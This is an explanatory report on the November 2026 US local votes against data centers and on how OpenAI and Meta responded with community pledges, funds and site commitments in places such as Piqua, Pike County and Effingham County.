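# How AI companies responded to the November 2026 votes against data centers

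## What voters decided on 3 November 2026

In the US midterm elections of 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local ballot measures about data centers, which house the computers that train and run AI models and provide other online services. Most of the measures were proposed town or county rules. Voters sided against data centers in 40 of them. On the same day, Texas, Ohio and Georgia elected governors who had campaigned against the expansion of data centers. AI companies want many more data centers than they have, so after the votes they had to work out where to build next and what to offer host communities.

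### What a data center is and why towns object

The industry measures data centers by the electrical power they draw, in megawatts or gigawatts (1,000 megawatts). Warehouse-sized ones are called "hyperscale". The Congressional Research Service attributes their construction to rising demand for storage and computing power, particularly for AI, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The largest draw as much power as a city. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Meta, the owner of Facebook, plans a data center of up to 1.4 gigawatts in Piqua, Ohio, which has 20,000 residents, and that a Texas site called Nexus Hubbard is to reach 6.4 gigawatts.

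One company often builds a data center that another company uses. Meta builds for itself, while the cloud companies (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle) build data centers and rent out the computing. Other developers are companies few residents will have heard of before a site plan arrives, such as Applied Digital in Harwood, North Dakota, EdgeConneX in Ashville, Ohio, and the property company Prologis in Trenton, Ohio. Nexus Hubbard will mostly serve Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A town council may therefore negotiate with one company over a site that will run another company's AI.

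Residents' complaints tend to start with electricity bills. Jamil Davis, who organizes for Black Voters Matter in northern Florida, said that utility bills and data centers came up at almost every door this fall (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*). A large site may need new substations, power lines and generating plants. If the utility spreads that cost over all its customers, households and other businesses pay part of it, and they may keep paying even if the developer shrinks or abandons the project.

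The other physical objections are to water use, the noise of cooling systems and generators, and the amount of land the sites take up. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) lists these alongside the benefits that supporters cite: jobs, investment, new infrastructure and property tax revenue. Memphis, Tennessee, where Black-led groups have fought pollution from a site belonging to Elon Musk's company xAI, has published a draft law on large data centers. According to *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026), the draft says these centers may bring extensive backup generators, substations, battery storage and cooling equipment, as well as heavy demand for power.

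Tax breaks and secrecy make these disputes worse. States and towns have offered developers tax breaks, so residents can end up with the nuisance of a data center and only part of the tax revenue. Developers have also asked local officials to sign non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which forbid the officials to reveal details of a project, so neighbors may learn of it late.

In June, Ohio's legislature tried to address several of the complaints with a bill that would have created a separate class of electricity rates for data centers, capped local tax abatements at 50 percent and regulated the water the sites take in and discharge. WYSU's *Tax break debate stalls new Ohio data center laws. What now?* (2026) reports that the bill died when House members objected to extending a state sales-tax break. Ohio towns therefore had no new state rules in November, when more than half of the country's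 data center measures were on their ballots.

### The measures by kind

Ohio had 21 of the 41 measures, Illinois seven, Maine four and Kansas three. California, Florida, Nevada, New Jersey, North Dakota and Wisconsin had one each. Mahoney found that more than half of the 41 began as citizens' initiatives. The table follows the list in *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026), published by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections.

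| What the measure would do | Number | Where | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban all data centers | 5 | Ohio 3, California 1, Florida 1 | Passed |
| Ban large ones only, or all with narrow exceptions | 12 | Ohio 8, Kansas 3, Maine 1 | Passed |
| Halt development for six months | 3 | Maine | Passed |
| Extend zoning to unincorporated land | 2 | Ohio | Passed |
| Require voters' approval of a project | 2 | Ohio 1, Wisconsin 1 | Passed |
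| Require financial guarantees from developers | 1 | Ohio | Passed |
| Advise against data centers | 2 | Illinois | Passed |
| Advise in favor of data centers | 7 | Illinois 5, New Jersey 1, Ohio 1 | Defeated |
| Open particular land to data centers | 5 | Ohio 4, Nevada 1 | Defeated |
| Uphold terms for talks with a developer | 1 | Ohio | Defeated |
| Add a review of large projects | 1 | North Dakota | Defeated |

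Seventeen of the 41 measures were bans of some sort. Nine were nonbinding advisory questions, including all seven in Illinois. Nearly all the votes went the same way, but their legal force varied greatly from town to town, so Mahoney goes too far in writing that voters everywhere except Harwood either banned construction or halted every planned facility.

The most common kind of ban limits a data center's size, and in Ohio the limit is usually 25 megawatts, about a fiftieth of what Meta plans in Piqua. A proposed amendment to the Ohio constitution uses the same limit, but its backers missed the deadline for this year's ballot and now hope for 2027. Henry noted in *Ohio proposed constitutional amendment to ban data centers* that such a limit would rule out most modern data centers, so it would leave room for a small server building but little that an AI company would want. Defiance adopted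 a 25-megawatt ban by 64.7 to 35.3 percent, according to the unofficial county results in Fox Business' *Voters reject data center expansion across US*. Sunbury passed one too, with a possible Amazon project in mind. Rogelberg (2026) reported in *Ohio already has 125 local data center moratoriums* that the fate of that project was still unclear the next morning.

The effect of a vote can depend on whether construction has begun, as in Trenton, where a 25-megawatt limit won by 80 to 20. The vote blocks the city's plan to annex 600 acres for an Amazon project, Nissley (2026) reported in *Trenton votes to ban data centers*. The effect on sites where work has begun is much less clear. Nissley thought the vote put in doubt a data center that Prologis is already building, and Knobel (2026), in *Trenton voters approve Issue 17, limiting new data centers to 25 megawatts*, also left its future open.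 Rogelberg, citing the local newspaper, wrote that a four-building Amazon campus under construction nearby would probably be unaffected.

Several places, including Edgewater, Florida, put their bans into the city charter, which a later council cannot rewrite by an ordinary vote. In Ohio, Granville passed a charter amendment by 82.5 to 17.5 percent and Pataskala by 73.6 to 26.4. Trapnell lists five Ohio communities with outright bans: Granville, Hubbard, Urbana, Upper Sandusky and Piqua. Ballotpedia lists only three full bans in the state. The difference probably comes from bans with narrow exceptions, which Ballotpedia classifies as partial. Piqua residents also recalled the mayor and two commissioners who had backed Meta's site.

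Voters in Maine approved three moratoriums (temporary halts to permits or construction), each for six months. Maine's secretary of state does not report local questions, so the vote counts have to come from the towns. A council can renew a moratorium. Six days after the election, the city council in Edmond, Oklahoma, voted 5 to 0 to extend an existing one to 30 June 2027. Until then, the city will not accept rezoning or building-permit applications for data centers. In Ohio, more than 125 local moratoriums were in force before the election.

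Other measures allow data centers under certain conditions. In Grove City, Ohio, voters must now approve any development that uses more than 50 acres, 20 megawatts or 500,000 gallons of water a day. Janesville, Wisconsin, will require a vote if a project on a former General Motors site costs more than $450 million. In Perry, Ohio, more than 87 percent of voters supported requiring hyperscale developers that want certain tax incentives to give the village financial guarantees.

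Voters rejected most of the projects and sites that officials had asked them to approve. In Wilmington, Ohio, around 80 percent voted against each of four rezonings for a $6 billion data center. Voters in Boulder City, Nevada, declined to add data centers to the permitted uses of a tract in the Eldorado Valley. In Ashville, 81.6 percent voted against a measure on the EdgeConneX site. Rogelberg described that as a vote to block a campus already under construction. Bonatesta described it more narrowly, as a referendum on a summary of terms to guide the village's negotiations with the company. On Bonatesta's account, voters rejected those terms, which does not necessarily stop construction.

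Harwood was the industry's one win. Its measure would have required an independent technical review, at least one public hearing and written findings before the city could approve large projects, including data centers. Voters rejected it by 325 to 105, as Greenwood (2026) reported in *North Dakota town bucks trend by voting in favor of data centers*. That headline overstates the result, because the new review would not have applied to Applied Digital's multibillion-dollar data center, for which the city council had already rezoned 320 acres in September 2025. Mayor Blake Hankey, who opposed the measure, objected to treating the result as a simple referendum on data centers. Residents who had pushed for the measure also disputed that reading. In Minot Daily News' *Residents challenge narrative behind data center vote* (2026), they said a campaign against it had played a major part in its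 defeat. If both sides are right, voters were rejecting extra procedure rather than endorsing data centers.

### Why the counts differ

News reports gave different counts of the results. The best one to use is Ballotpedia's, which Bonatesta published on 6 November and covers only measures on the ballot on 3 November. By that count, voters went against data centers on 40 of 41 measures. They passed 27 restrictive or critical measures and rejected 13 favorable ones.

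Ballotpedia's other figure, 46 of 47 measures favoring limits, covers the year up to 4 November. EconoTimes' *Ballotpedia Says 46 of 47 Data Center Measures Favor Limits* (2026) explains that the extra six are earlier votes. All six favored limits. CP&DR's *June 2, 2026 Ballot Measure Results* records that voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centers on 2 June by 86 to 14 percent, although at least one project there was nearly ready to build. Port Washington, Wisconsin, had voted by 2,710 to 1,371 to require voters' consent to large tax-incentive districts. Ballotpedia identified at least 50 measures in 13 states for all of 2026. The last three were scheduled for December, two in Clarksville, Arkansas, and one, a proposed ban, in Mandan, North Dakota.

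The polling firm Redbud Consulting published a longer list of election-day contests than Ballotpedia's in *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026). It drew on Ballotpedia, county election offices, local reporting and another roundup, and recorded each result as "restrict" or "allow", so that a no to a pro-development question would count as a restriction. Late on election night, 33 restrictive measures had passed or were ahead in Redbud's tracker, with roughly a dozen places still to report, according to News From The States' *Voters across the country reject data centers* (2026). On 4 November, Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections* gave Redbud's count as 33 wins for restriction, six leads, one defeat and five places without results, a total of 45. A score of 43 to 1 is too large for Ballotpedia's 41 contests. It would fit Redbud's 45 with one result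 outstanding, though that is an inference from the arithmetic.

The *Washington Post* reported that voters in "at least 38 jurisdictions" passed limits or blocked data centers, a figure Fox Business repeated on 5 November. This is a count of places, not measures, and some places voted on more than one measure. Wilmington voted on four. On Ballotpedia's list, Ohio's 21 measures came from 18 municipalities, so at most 37 places nationwide could have sided with limits. The *Post* must have used a slightly different list or a looser definition.

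None of these tallies is based on certified results. Redbud says this about its own tracker, and the Ohio percentages above are unofficial. Certification seems unlikely to change the overall pattern, because even Defiance, the closest contest with a vote share reported above, had a margin of 29 points.

### The new governors

Texas and Georgia had none of the 41 measures, so voters there could vote on the issue of data centers mainly through the governor's race. These races may also matter more to the companies than any town's vote, since a governor can push for statewide rules.

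In Texas the Democrat Gina Hinojosa defeated the Republican governor, Greg Abbott. Hinojosa had blamed Abbott for the speed of the build-out, though Abbott had told the state's environmental regulator in September to halt data center permits. Hinojosa promised tougher protection for ratepayers and the environment, and a moratorium on new projects until Texas had laws to protect property rights, air and water and to deal with the demand for electricity. Stanciuc pointed out that the legislative session that could pass these laws ends in mid-2027. If lawmakers fail to agree by then, the moratorium could last a long time.

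Keisha Lance Bottoms, the Democrat who won in Georgia, made greater accountability for data center developers a central part of her campaign. This promise is less specific than Hinojosa's, and companies could interpret it as a major commitment or a minor one.

Ohio's governor-elect, the Democrat Amy Acton, supports both a moratorium and stricter regulation. She will also decide whether to restore the state's sales and use tax break for new data centers. The tax break has been frozen since May, and the outgoing governor, Mike DeWine, said in August that the freeze would last until the end of his term, according to WYSU's *DeWine* (2026).

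## OpenAI's pledges two days after the vote

On 5 November 2026, OpenAI published two documents about data centers. The National Community Compact lists what the company will do for places that host its sites. The Compute Campus Policy Blueprint lists rules that OpenAI wants governments to impose on every developer. "Compute campus" is the company's new name for a large data center site.

OpenAI said it was working on the pledges before the vote, according to *OpenAI says it will protect local resources* (Moon, 2026). Chris Lehane, the company's chief global affairs officer, still presented them as an answer to voters. "We need to listen and respond with concrete action," he wrote on LinkedIn that day (quoted in *OpenAI wants to win over data-center opponents by calling them ‘compute campuses’*, Sataua, 2026).

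The compact deals with most of the complaints residents had raised, including electricity bills, water, noise and secrecy. Its main limitation is that it covers only future campuses that OpenAI "owns and operates", while other companies are building most of the large sites OpenAI has announced.

### The compact, clause by clause

OpenAI's *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure* introduced the national compact together with the blueprint, and Slashdot's *OpenAI Responds to US Midterm Elections With New Commitment to Communities* (2026) reprinted the main commitments. The national compact is a template, and each future campus will get a local compact that combines those commitments with local priorities. OpenAI will consult residents early enough for their views to shape the plans, name a local contact for the life of each campus and report publicly every year. None of these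 commitments binds the company until a contract, permit or law incorporates it.

OpenAI pledged to pay the full cost of the electricity it uses and of the infrastructure needed to serve it. Deutscher (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI makes new data center commitments, AI policy recommendations* that it had already promised this in January. The pledge doesn't cover increases in other customers' bills. In many regions power plants sell into a shared market, where a very large new customer can push up the price even if it pays all its own costs.

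If OpenAI delays, reduces or cancels a project, a utility's other customers can be left paying for equipment built for that one campus. To protect them, OpenAI also promises "financial assurances" before major spending begins. How much protection these give will depend on their form. A cash deposit would keep its value if OpenAI ran into financial trouble, but the company's own guarantee might not.

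OpenAI will also cut its data centers' power use when demand on the grid is particularly high, Deutscher reported. Utilities build for the few hours of the year when demand peaks, so they need less new equipment to serve a customer that can cut back in those hours.

OpenAI will write a water plan for each campus and "prioritize" closed-loop or low-water cooling. A closed-loop system recirculates the same water, while a conventional cooling tower evaporates it and needs a constant supply. The word "prioritize" allows OpenAI to choose a system that uses more water where the alternatives cost too much. The promise to publish water and electricity use for each site may therefore be more useful to residents, because a town could learn very little about its own wells from a company-wide total.

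OpenAI says it will publish construction plans and independent noise studies "before operations begin and annually afterward". Residents might therefore not see a noise study until the building is finished, when the only remaining remedies are barriers and quieter fans. Deutscher gave an earlier date, before construction starts. OpenAI's own text is more reliable on this, but a local compact could set the earlier date.

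Accounts also differ on NDAs. In the text that Slashdot reprinted, OpenAI promises not to use NDAs with public officials. Sataua described a narrower promise, that OpenAI will not require officials to sign one as a condition of discussions or negotiations. Officials could still sign voluntarily under that version, and a small town that badly wants a project may not feel free to refuse.

Both versions still allow OpenAI to protect "legitimate security information, trade secrets, or proprietary or competitively sensitive information". The company calls these protections narrow, but the last category could be broad. A developer could plausibly argue that the price it pays for power, how much power it wants or the land it hopes to buy next is competitively sensitive, and neighbors tend to want this kind of information early.

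OpenAI promised to publish the number of jobs it expects at each campus, work with unions and training providers to prepare residents for them, and report every year on hiring and apprenticeships. It also promised "sustained investments" in priorities that residents help choose. These pledges would let a town see whether a campus had hired local people, but they set no minimum number of local hires.

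### The rules OpenAI wants for every developer

In the blueprint, OpenAI asks lawmakers to make several of these commitments mandatory for the whole industry. Large power users would have to cover the costs they create, and the law would limit developers' use of NDAs. Governments would disclose the tax incentives they grant and attach provisions for recovering the money. Developers would get flexible grid connections and, as Deutscher reported, incentives to use less power when the grid is under stress.

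Some of these rules would also help OpenAI. If every developer must pay for its own grid upgrades, a company that has already promised to pay no longer has a cost disadvantage. Flexible connections could help OpenAI even more. A utility with no spare capacity on the hottest afternoon of the year may have plenty at other times. If a campus agrees to use less power on that afternoon, the utility may be able to connect it without waiting for a new power plant.

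The tax proposal is more cautious. A recovery provision, often called a clawback, lets a government take back some of a tax break if the developer does not deliver what it promised, such as a number of jobs. OpenAI's proposed rules for disclosing and recovering incentives assume that incentives will continue. But Curi (2026) wrote in *Tech giants turn to cash, concessions for AI rebrand* that tax breaks "are dead and face repeal". Ohio's sales-tax break is already frozen, so OpenAI may be proposing conditions there for a benefit that no longer exists.

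Before the election, VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Behind the Curtain* that OpenAI would propose state legislation giving people a meaningful say in how projects are built and what benefits they receive. Such laws would greatly extend the reach of OpenAI's promises, because they would apply to the developers that build sites for OpenAI as well as to OpenAI itself. Without them, residents near those sites have to rely on separate local commitments.

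### Which sites the compact covers

The compact covers only future campuses that OpenAI both owns and operates. The largest site to check against these conditions is in Pike County, in southern Ohio. On 17 August, OpenAI (2026) announced an agreement for about 8 gigawatts of computing there, on private land and part of a former federal uranium enrichment site. That is between five and six times the size of the data center that Meta plans in Piqua. SB Energy, an infrastructure business of the Japanese investor SoftBank, will build, own and operate the Pike County data center and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years, so the compact does not cover it.

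The county has separate commitments from August. SB Energy will pay for all the grid upgrades and new transmission lines that the site needs. The cooling will be closed-loop, a firmer commitment than the compact's "prioritize". OpenAI will report each year on local hiring, community investment, water and energy, and it plans to turn its principles into specific public measures in an Ohio Community Compact. It made no promises in August about noise studies, NDAs or financial assurances to protect other customers.

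The lack of assurances matters because the project depends on a lot of construction that hasn't happened yet. The first 800 megawatts, a tenth of the total, should be available in 2028, mostly through existing equipment owned by the local utility, AEP. The rest will need new transmission lines and new power plants, some of them gas-fired. OpenAI will start paying only as completed capacity becomes available to lease. Nvidia, whose chips will fill the site, will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy and provide credit support for the land, power and buildings of the first 4.25 gigawatts. This support should reassure lenders, but whether it would also protect AEP's other customers depends on SB Energy's terms with the utility.

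OpenAI put the benefits for Pike County and Ohio at more than $160 million. About half of that is cash for the community, with $40 million from OpenAI and $40 million that SB Energy had already promised. Of that cash, $6 million is for childcare, which local families had named as a priority. The remaining $84 million of the total is $100 in credits for Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, for each of about 844,000 college students in Ohio. The credits may be useful, but they cost OpenAI less than their face value, and most will go to students who don't live near the site.

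OpenAI expects 35,000 construction jobs over six years and 2,500 long-term operating jobs, so most of the jobs would be temporary. Still, 2,500 permanent jobs would be a lot for a rural county.

Effingham County, Georgia, is a harder case. OpenAI's *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*, published on 22 July, said the company was "designing and developing" a site there called Project Camellia. OpenAI is itself contracting with the utility, Georgia Power, for 3.2 gigawatts, to arrive in phases between 2028 and 2032. This makes it look much more like an owner than it does in Pike County, but it could still sell the site or hire someone else to run it. The project also predates the compact by more than three months, so OpenAI could argue that it is not a "future" campus.

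In some respects Effingham residents already have stronger promises than the compact would give them. OpenAI told them the project would not raise their electricity rates, a promise about the rates themselves and not only about who pays which costs. It also pointed to state rules that bar the utility from passing the project's costs on to existing ratepayers. Georgia Power may cut up to 1,000 of the site's 3,200 megawatts when demand is high. OpenAI also plans annual independent audits and a Georgia Community Compact, according to Data Centre Magazine's *OpenAI*.

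Effingham will also receive more cash from OpenAI than Pike County will. The company has committed $80 million on top of its tax payments, Sataua reported, including $4.8 million for free school meals for all 14,000 pupils in the county. The meals are a visible benefit for families, at about $343 per pupil, but account for only 6 percent of the $80 million.

The compact leaves out the sites that partners are building under Stargate, OpenAI's program for large AI data centers. SiliconANGLE (2025) described three of them: Abilene, Texas, where Oracle had started building; Lordstown, Ohio, where SoftBank had broken ground; and Milam County, Texas, which SB Energy was to develop. OpenAI divides the work this way deliberately, explaining in *Building the compute infrastructure for the intelligence age* that partners help it move faster, build more efficiently and keep its options open as the technology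 changes.

These sites are covered by OpenAI's older Stargate Community plan, from January 2026, which addresses energy, water and the workforce. AI News' *OpenAI details community focused plans for Stargate AI infrastructure campuses* reports that every Stargate site will have its own local plan, shaped by community input. According to Gend's *Stargate Community*, OpenAI said that its operations should not raise local electricity prices, and that, depending on the region, it might pay for new generation and grid upgrades or reduce a campus's electricity use at peak times. The January plan therefore applies to more of OpenAI's existing sites than the November compact does, though its terms vary more from place to place.

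| Site | Who is building it | Covered by the compact? | Separate commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pike County, Ohio | SB Energy, as owner and operator | No | August principles; Ohio compact planned |
| Effingham County, Georgia | OpenAI, as developer | Unclear | July commitments; Georgia compact planned |
| Abilene, Texas | Oracle | No | Local plan under the January program |
| Lordstown, Ohio | SoftBank | No | Local plan under the January program |
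| Milam County, Texas | SB Energy | No | Local plan under the January program |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | Vantage and Oracle | No | January program; education donation |
| Saline, Michigan | Related Digital | No | January program |

The scope matters in Port Washington and Saline because opponents there were reacting to sites that OpenAI will use, and they may not care who owns them. Port Washington's voters had demanded a say over large tax-incentive districts before November. In Saline, people protested in July against "The Barn", a data center that Related Digital is developing for Oracle and OpenAI.

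On 10 August, OpenAI (2026) tried to reassure the Texas government by announcing a letter to Governor Greg Abbott that set out its commitment to responsible development in the state. Abbott has since lost to Gina Hinojosa, so the company will have to make its case again to her.

OpenAI could close much of the gap by requiring its partners to accept the compact's terms in each lease. A tenant that takes 8 gigawatts for 20 years has plenty of bargaining power. In its November announcement, the company wrote that people should be able to count on such commitments "wherever AI infrastructure is built", but it limited its own to the campuses it owns and operates.

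### Lehane's case for the campuses

Lehane argues that data centers can benefit their host communities and that the industry has failed to show this. Lehane told Curi that to win communities over, companies must make clear that the sites can be "long-term, durable, economically transformative projects". In the interview with VandeHei and Allen before the vote, Lehane called the public argument over data centers "democracy in action" and said that communities should hold companies accountable.

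The new name is part of OpenAI's argument in the blueprint that a data center's economic role extends beyond its buildings, because its specialized equipment and regular hardware upgrades can create lasting demand for skilled workers and local suppliers. That is a better argument than one based on construction jobs, since the chips in an AI data center need replacing every few years. But it is unclear how much of the work would go to local firms, because the most valuable part of an upgrade is the chips, which a rural county will not make.

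Curi reported that some policymakers and consumer advocates regarded the name as a gimmick. Lehane replied that it was meant to "provoke that conversation". The brand strategist Allen Adamson told Sataua that the word "campus" suggests a university rather than a warehouse, and that a new name works best after the product has improved. By that standard OpenAI introduced the name too early, because it did so on the same day as the commitments, before it had built any campuses under them.

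Lehane also compared the turnaround that AI companies need to Bill Clinton's reelection in 1996, two years after Democrats lost both houses of Congress. "A lot happens in two years," he told Curi, adding that smart people take messages from voters and respond to them.

The comparison is encouraging for OpenAI but fits only part of its problem. Clinton needed voters to change their minds by the next election, but a developer facing a ban in a city charter also needs them to vote again to remove it. The comparison works better for state and national politics, where the companies can still influence laws that haven't been written. Lehane seems to be thinking mostly of politics at those levels, since he told VandeHei and Allen that AI would be "*the* issue in 2028".

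### The Brockmans' donations

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million to Leading the Future, a super PAC also backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. A super PAC is a political group that can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it does not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future campaigned against candidates who wanted stricter regulation of AI and of data center expansion, especially those who supported moratoriums, according to Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*.

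The super PAC said the couple had promised $50 million in total. On 30 September, the *New York Times* reported that Brockman was backing away from the second $25 million. He told staff that there were no plans to give it and called the matter "so much of a distraction", according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). Pressure from inside the company was a major reason. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) describes the dispute using internal Slack messages.

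The Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 also reported a $25 million gift from the couple (*OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*). This may be the original donation, but if it was a new one, Brockman had changed course again.

The donations were personal, and the reported withdrawal came more than a month before the election, so it cannot have been a response to the result. The donations still make Lehane's message harder to deliver, because a resident who supported a moratorium in November could fairly ask why OpenAI's president had helped fund a campaign against politicians who shared that view.

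### What OpenAI has said since

OpenAI's next statement came on 6 November, when Sarah Friar, its chief financial officer, told CNBC that the midterms made her think about "how do we keep investing to meet that customer demand". She said that OpenAI would keep working to get into communities and build trust with them, "so we can get the compute we need". Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Hears Voters’ Overwhelming Rebuke To Data Centers*, took this as a sign that OpenAI was ignoring the voters. That is a little harsh, since Friar acknowledged the need for trust, but she did not suggest that the company might build less.

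Friar also said that meeting demand started with OpenAI's relationships with "all of the hyperscalers", the biggest data center companies. This also limits the compact's reach, because when OpenAI rents computing from a cloud company, the cloud company's own promises apply to the site. Residents may not know that OpenAI is a customer.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was more conciliatory at a conference in Menlo Park, California, on 16 November. He said that data centers would get built but that the industry's engagement with communities was "not working for people", according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Acknowledges Public Anger Over Data Centers* (2026). "The ecosystem will adapt," he added. His reported remarks included no further commitments.

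Altman also expressed "a lot of sympathy" for people who do not want a data center in their community, and said "we have a giant country. We have a lot of space." His remark suggests that OpenAI could leave unwilling towns alone and build somewhere else, while Lehane wants to persuade towns that a campus would transform their economy. The company may well do both, but it needs more than space. In describing its search for new Stargate sites, OpenAI also listed power, transmission, permits, workers and community support.

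## Meta's response

Meta has no counterpart to the compact that OpenAI published two days after the election. No public statement about the votes by the company or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, is known from 4 November to early December 2026, though a spokesperson may have answered a local reporter's question without wider coverage. Even if Meta did stay silent, that would be weak evidence of its plans, because a company with signed agreements in a town that has just voted against it has good reason to keep quiet whether it intends to fight, renegotiate or leave.

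Meta's actions before the vote are much clearer. In August, Zuckerberg announced a $1 billion fund for places that host the company's data centers, and eight days later Meta made a separate offer to Piqua, Ohio. According to the AI news site Implicator.ai, the company had also built a bipartisan team in Washington before the election. Meta may have been preparing for a hostile electorate, but these actions can't count as a response to the results.

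### Piqua

Piqua's city commission approved the data center, the largest project in the city, before residents knew which company would run it. By 12 June, the commission had already approved the project, and a residents' group called Save Piqua was planning legal action against the project and the city, according to WHIO's *Community group planning to take legal action over Piqua data center plans* (2026). The public learned that the company was Meta more than two months later, on 18 August, according to WHIO's *Meta revealed as company behind proposed Piqua data center* (2026).

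Once its name was public, Meta pledged $8 million to the city of Piqua for emergency services, or about $400 for each of the city's 20,000 residents. The company also said it saw "a real opportunity in Piqua" and would invest $1 billion directly in the region "upon the project moving forward".

The $1 billion for Piqua appears to be the price of the data center itself, not part of the fund for host communities across the country that Zuckerberg had announced the week before. *After the midterms, Big Tech’s AI data center problem is only getting* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Meta plans to spend that amount on building the data center. Most of the money would therefore go into Meta's own property.

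The Piqua figure is also surprisingly small for a site of up to 1.4 gigawatts. Meta's project in Lebanon, Indiana, is to cost $10 billion, and the data center that voters rejected in Wilmington, Ohio, would have cost $6 billion. The figure probably covers only a first phase or leaves out the chips.

On 3 November, Piqua's voters amended the city charter to restrict data centers and removed three of the officials in charge. WHIO's *ELECTION 2026* (2026) describes the amendment as a ban on all data centers in the city, as does Trapnell, but AIStockWire's *Eight Ohio Towns Voted to Ban Data Centers Above 25 Megawatts* (2026) describes a size limit. The size limit is more likely to be right, because WHIO's October preview, *Special election in Piqua to address Meta data center and council recalls* (2026), said that residents would vote on size regulations. The difference hardly matters for Meta,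 because its project far exceeds the limit.

Piqua voters chose "overwhelmingly" both to restrict data centers and to recall the officials, according to *Piqua voters reject data centers, recall city commissioners* (Ali, 2026). AIStockWire found that support in the eight Ohio places that adopted the 25-megawatt limit ranged from 60.7 percent in the city of Oregon to 82.45 percent in Granville, so Piqua's share lies between those figures.

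Reports also describe the recalled officials either as three commissioners or as the mayor and two commissioners. These are presumably the same three people, with the mayor sitting on the commission. The special election also covered possible successors, according to Mercer County Outlook's *Miami County to hold Special Election for Piqua Ballot Issues* (2026), so the city could start replacing the officials without waiting for a later ballot. Piqua will hold another election in February, and WHIO expects the argument over data centers to continue.

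The city had signed development and utility agreements for the project before the vote, and AIStockWire found it unclear whether the new limit applies to it. Meta could argue that a charter amendment cannot undo the city's earlier contracts. The US Constitution restricts laws that impair existing contracts, although courts allow exceptions. Opponents could reply that an agreement to develop a site is not a permit to build on it, and that a project still needing permits must meet the rules in force when it applies for them. Which argument is stronger would depend on the wording of the agreements and how far the permitting process had progressed by 3 November.

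The new commissioners will have a lot of influence over this because the city is a party to the agreements. If Meta goes to court, the commission will decide how hard to defend the limit. If Meta wants to renegotiate, it will have to deal with commissioners who hold their seats because voters removed Meta's supporters.

By 5 November, Vantage Data Centers had said that its project in Oregon, Ohio, would not go ahead as proposed. The same limit had passed there by the narrowest margin of the eight. Meta is not known to have said whether its Piqua project will go ahead. Its agreements may give it a reason to wait, because it would lose any rights they contain if it withdrew.

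Meta could also look for land nearby, since each of the eight limits applies only inside the city or village that adopted it. But Piqua's agreements include utility service, and a site outside the city might need a new source of power and water, as well as approval from another local government.

### The August fund

Zuckerberg announced the fund on 10 August in *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word letter mostly about who should have access to AI more capable than people. Semafor's *US tech leaders stage data center charm offensive* (2026) treated the announcement as part of an industry response to growing backlash from both parties. Meta was therefore already trying to win over host communities three months before the vote.

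The letter also contains what Zuckerberg called "our community compact", a term OpenAI would use in November for its own, much more detailed pledges. In the passage quoted in Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*, Zuckerberg wrote that communities must benefit significantly from each project, through well-paid local jobs, investment in schools and public services, care for the environment and "ensuring energy prices don't rise".

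Meta's promise on energy prices is potentially stronger than OpenAI's because, read literally, it would also cover increases that come from the wider power market. But Zuckerberg did not explain in that passage how Meta would keep prices down or which prices he meant. Residents would have trouble proving that Meta had broken the promise, because electricity prices also rise for reasons unrelated to data centers.

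The Next Web's *Meta is giving $1bn to data centre towns* pointed out that the letter had one sentence about the fund. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that the money would benefit teachers, first responders, and energy and water infrastructure, and that Meta was also starting a skilled-trades training program.

In *Lebanon, Jeffersonville expected to receive part of $1B Meta campaign* (Gerber, 2026), Francis Brennan, a public affairs manager at Meta, said the fund will be available in every US community where Meta "owns and operates" a data center. He said the company will design its spending around local needs and would "have more to share on this soon". Two weeks after the announcement, the head of the economic development agency in Lebanon's county praised Meta as a partner, but local officials had few details of what they would get.

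OpenAI's compact has the same ownership condition. The condition should exclude fewer places for Meta than for OpenAI, because Meta usually builds data centers for its own use, though it could still exclude places where Meta leases a data center from investors. It also means that Piqua, which has no Meta data center, has no claim on the fund unless the project goes ahead.

Lebanon gives a better idea of what Meta will commit to when it gets specific. Construction of a 1,500-acre campus began there this year, and in February Meta announced these contributions:

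- $1 million a year for 20 years to a county trust, to help families in need with their energy costs
- more than $75 million for public water and wastewater projects
- about $45 million for public roads.

These add up to at least $140 million, or 1.4 percent of the project's cost. A campus of that size needs water and roads itself, so some of the infrastructure money is probably an ordinary cost of building there. The energy assistance is the part that most clearly goes to households, but it does not lower electricity rates, and families who earn too much to qualify will get nothing from it if rates go up.

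Gerber reported that in Indiana, Meta's investments in Lebanon and in Jeffersonville, where it was due to open an $800 million data center later in the year, had not slowed "fierce pushback" from residents. This is some evidence that a larger sum would not have changed Piqua's vote, although Gerber was writing before either city had received any money from the new fund.

### The teacher bonuses in Louisiana

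Meta's favorite example of a community that has gained from a data center is Richland Parish, Louisiana. The company's experience there partly inspired the fund, according to Alabama Political Reporter (2026). Gallinaro (2026), in *Meta to increase funding or Richland Parish AI data center*, reported that Meta raised its planned spending on the site from $10 billion to $50 billion in July. Louisiana's governor, Jeff Landry, presented the expansion as proof that an aggressive strategy to attract investment was working, according to Hawkins (2026), in *Meta is investing $40B more to expand Richland Parish data center project*.

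Teachers in the parish received bonuses of $50,935 each this year, for a total of $13.76 million, according to school records cited in 99.9 KTDY's *Data Center Money Paid $50,935 Bonuses in Richland Parish*. That total would pay for about 270 full bonuses.

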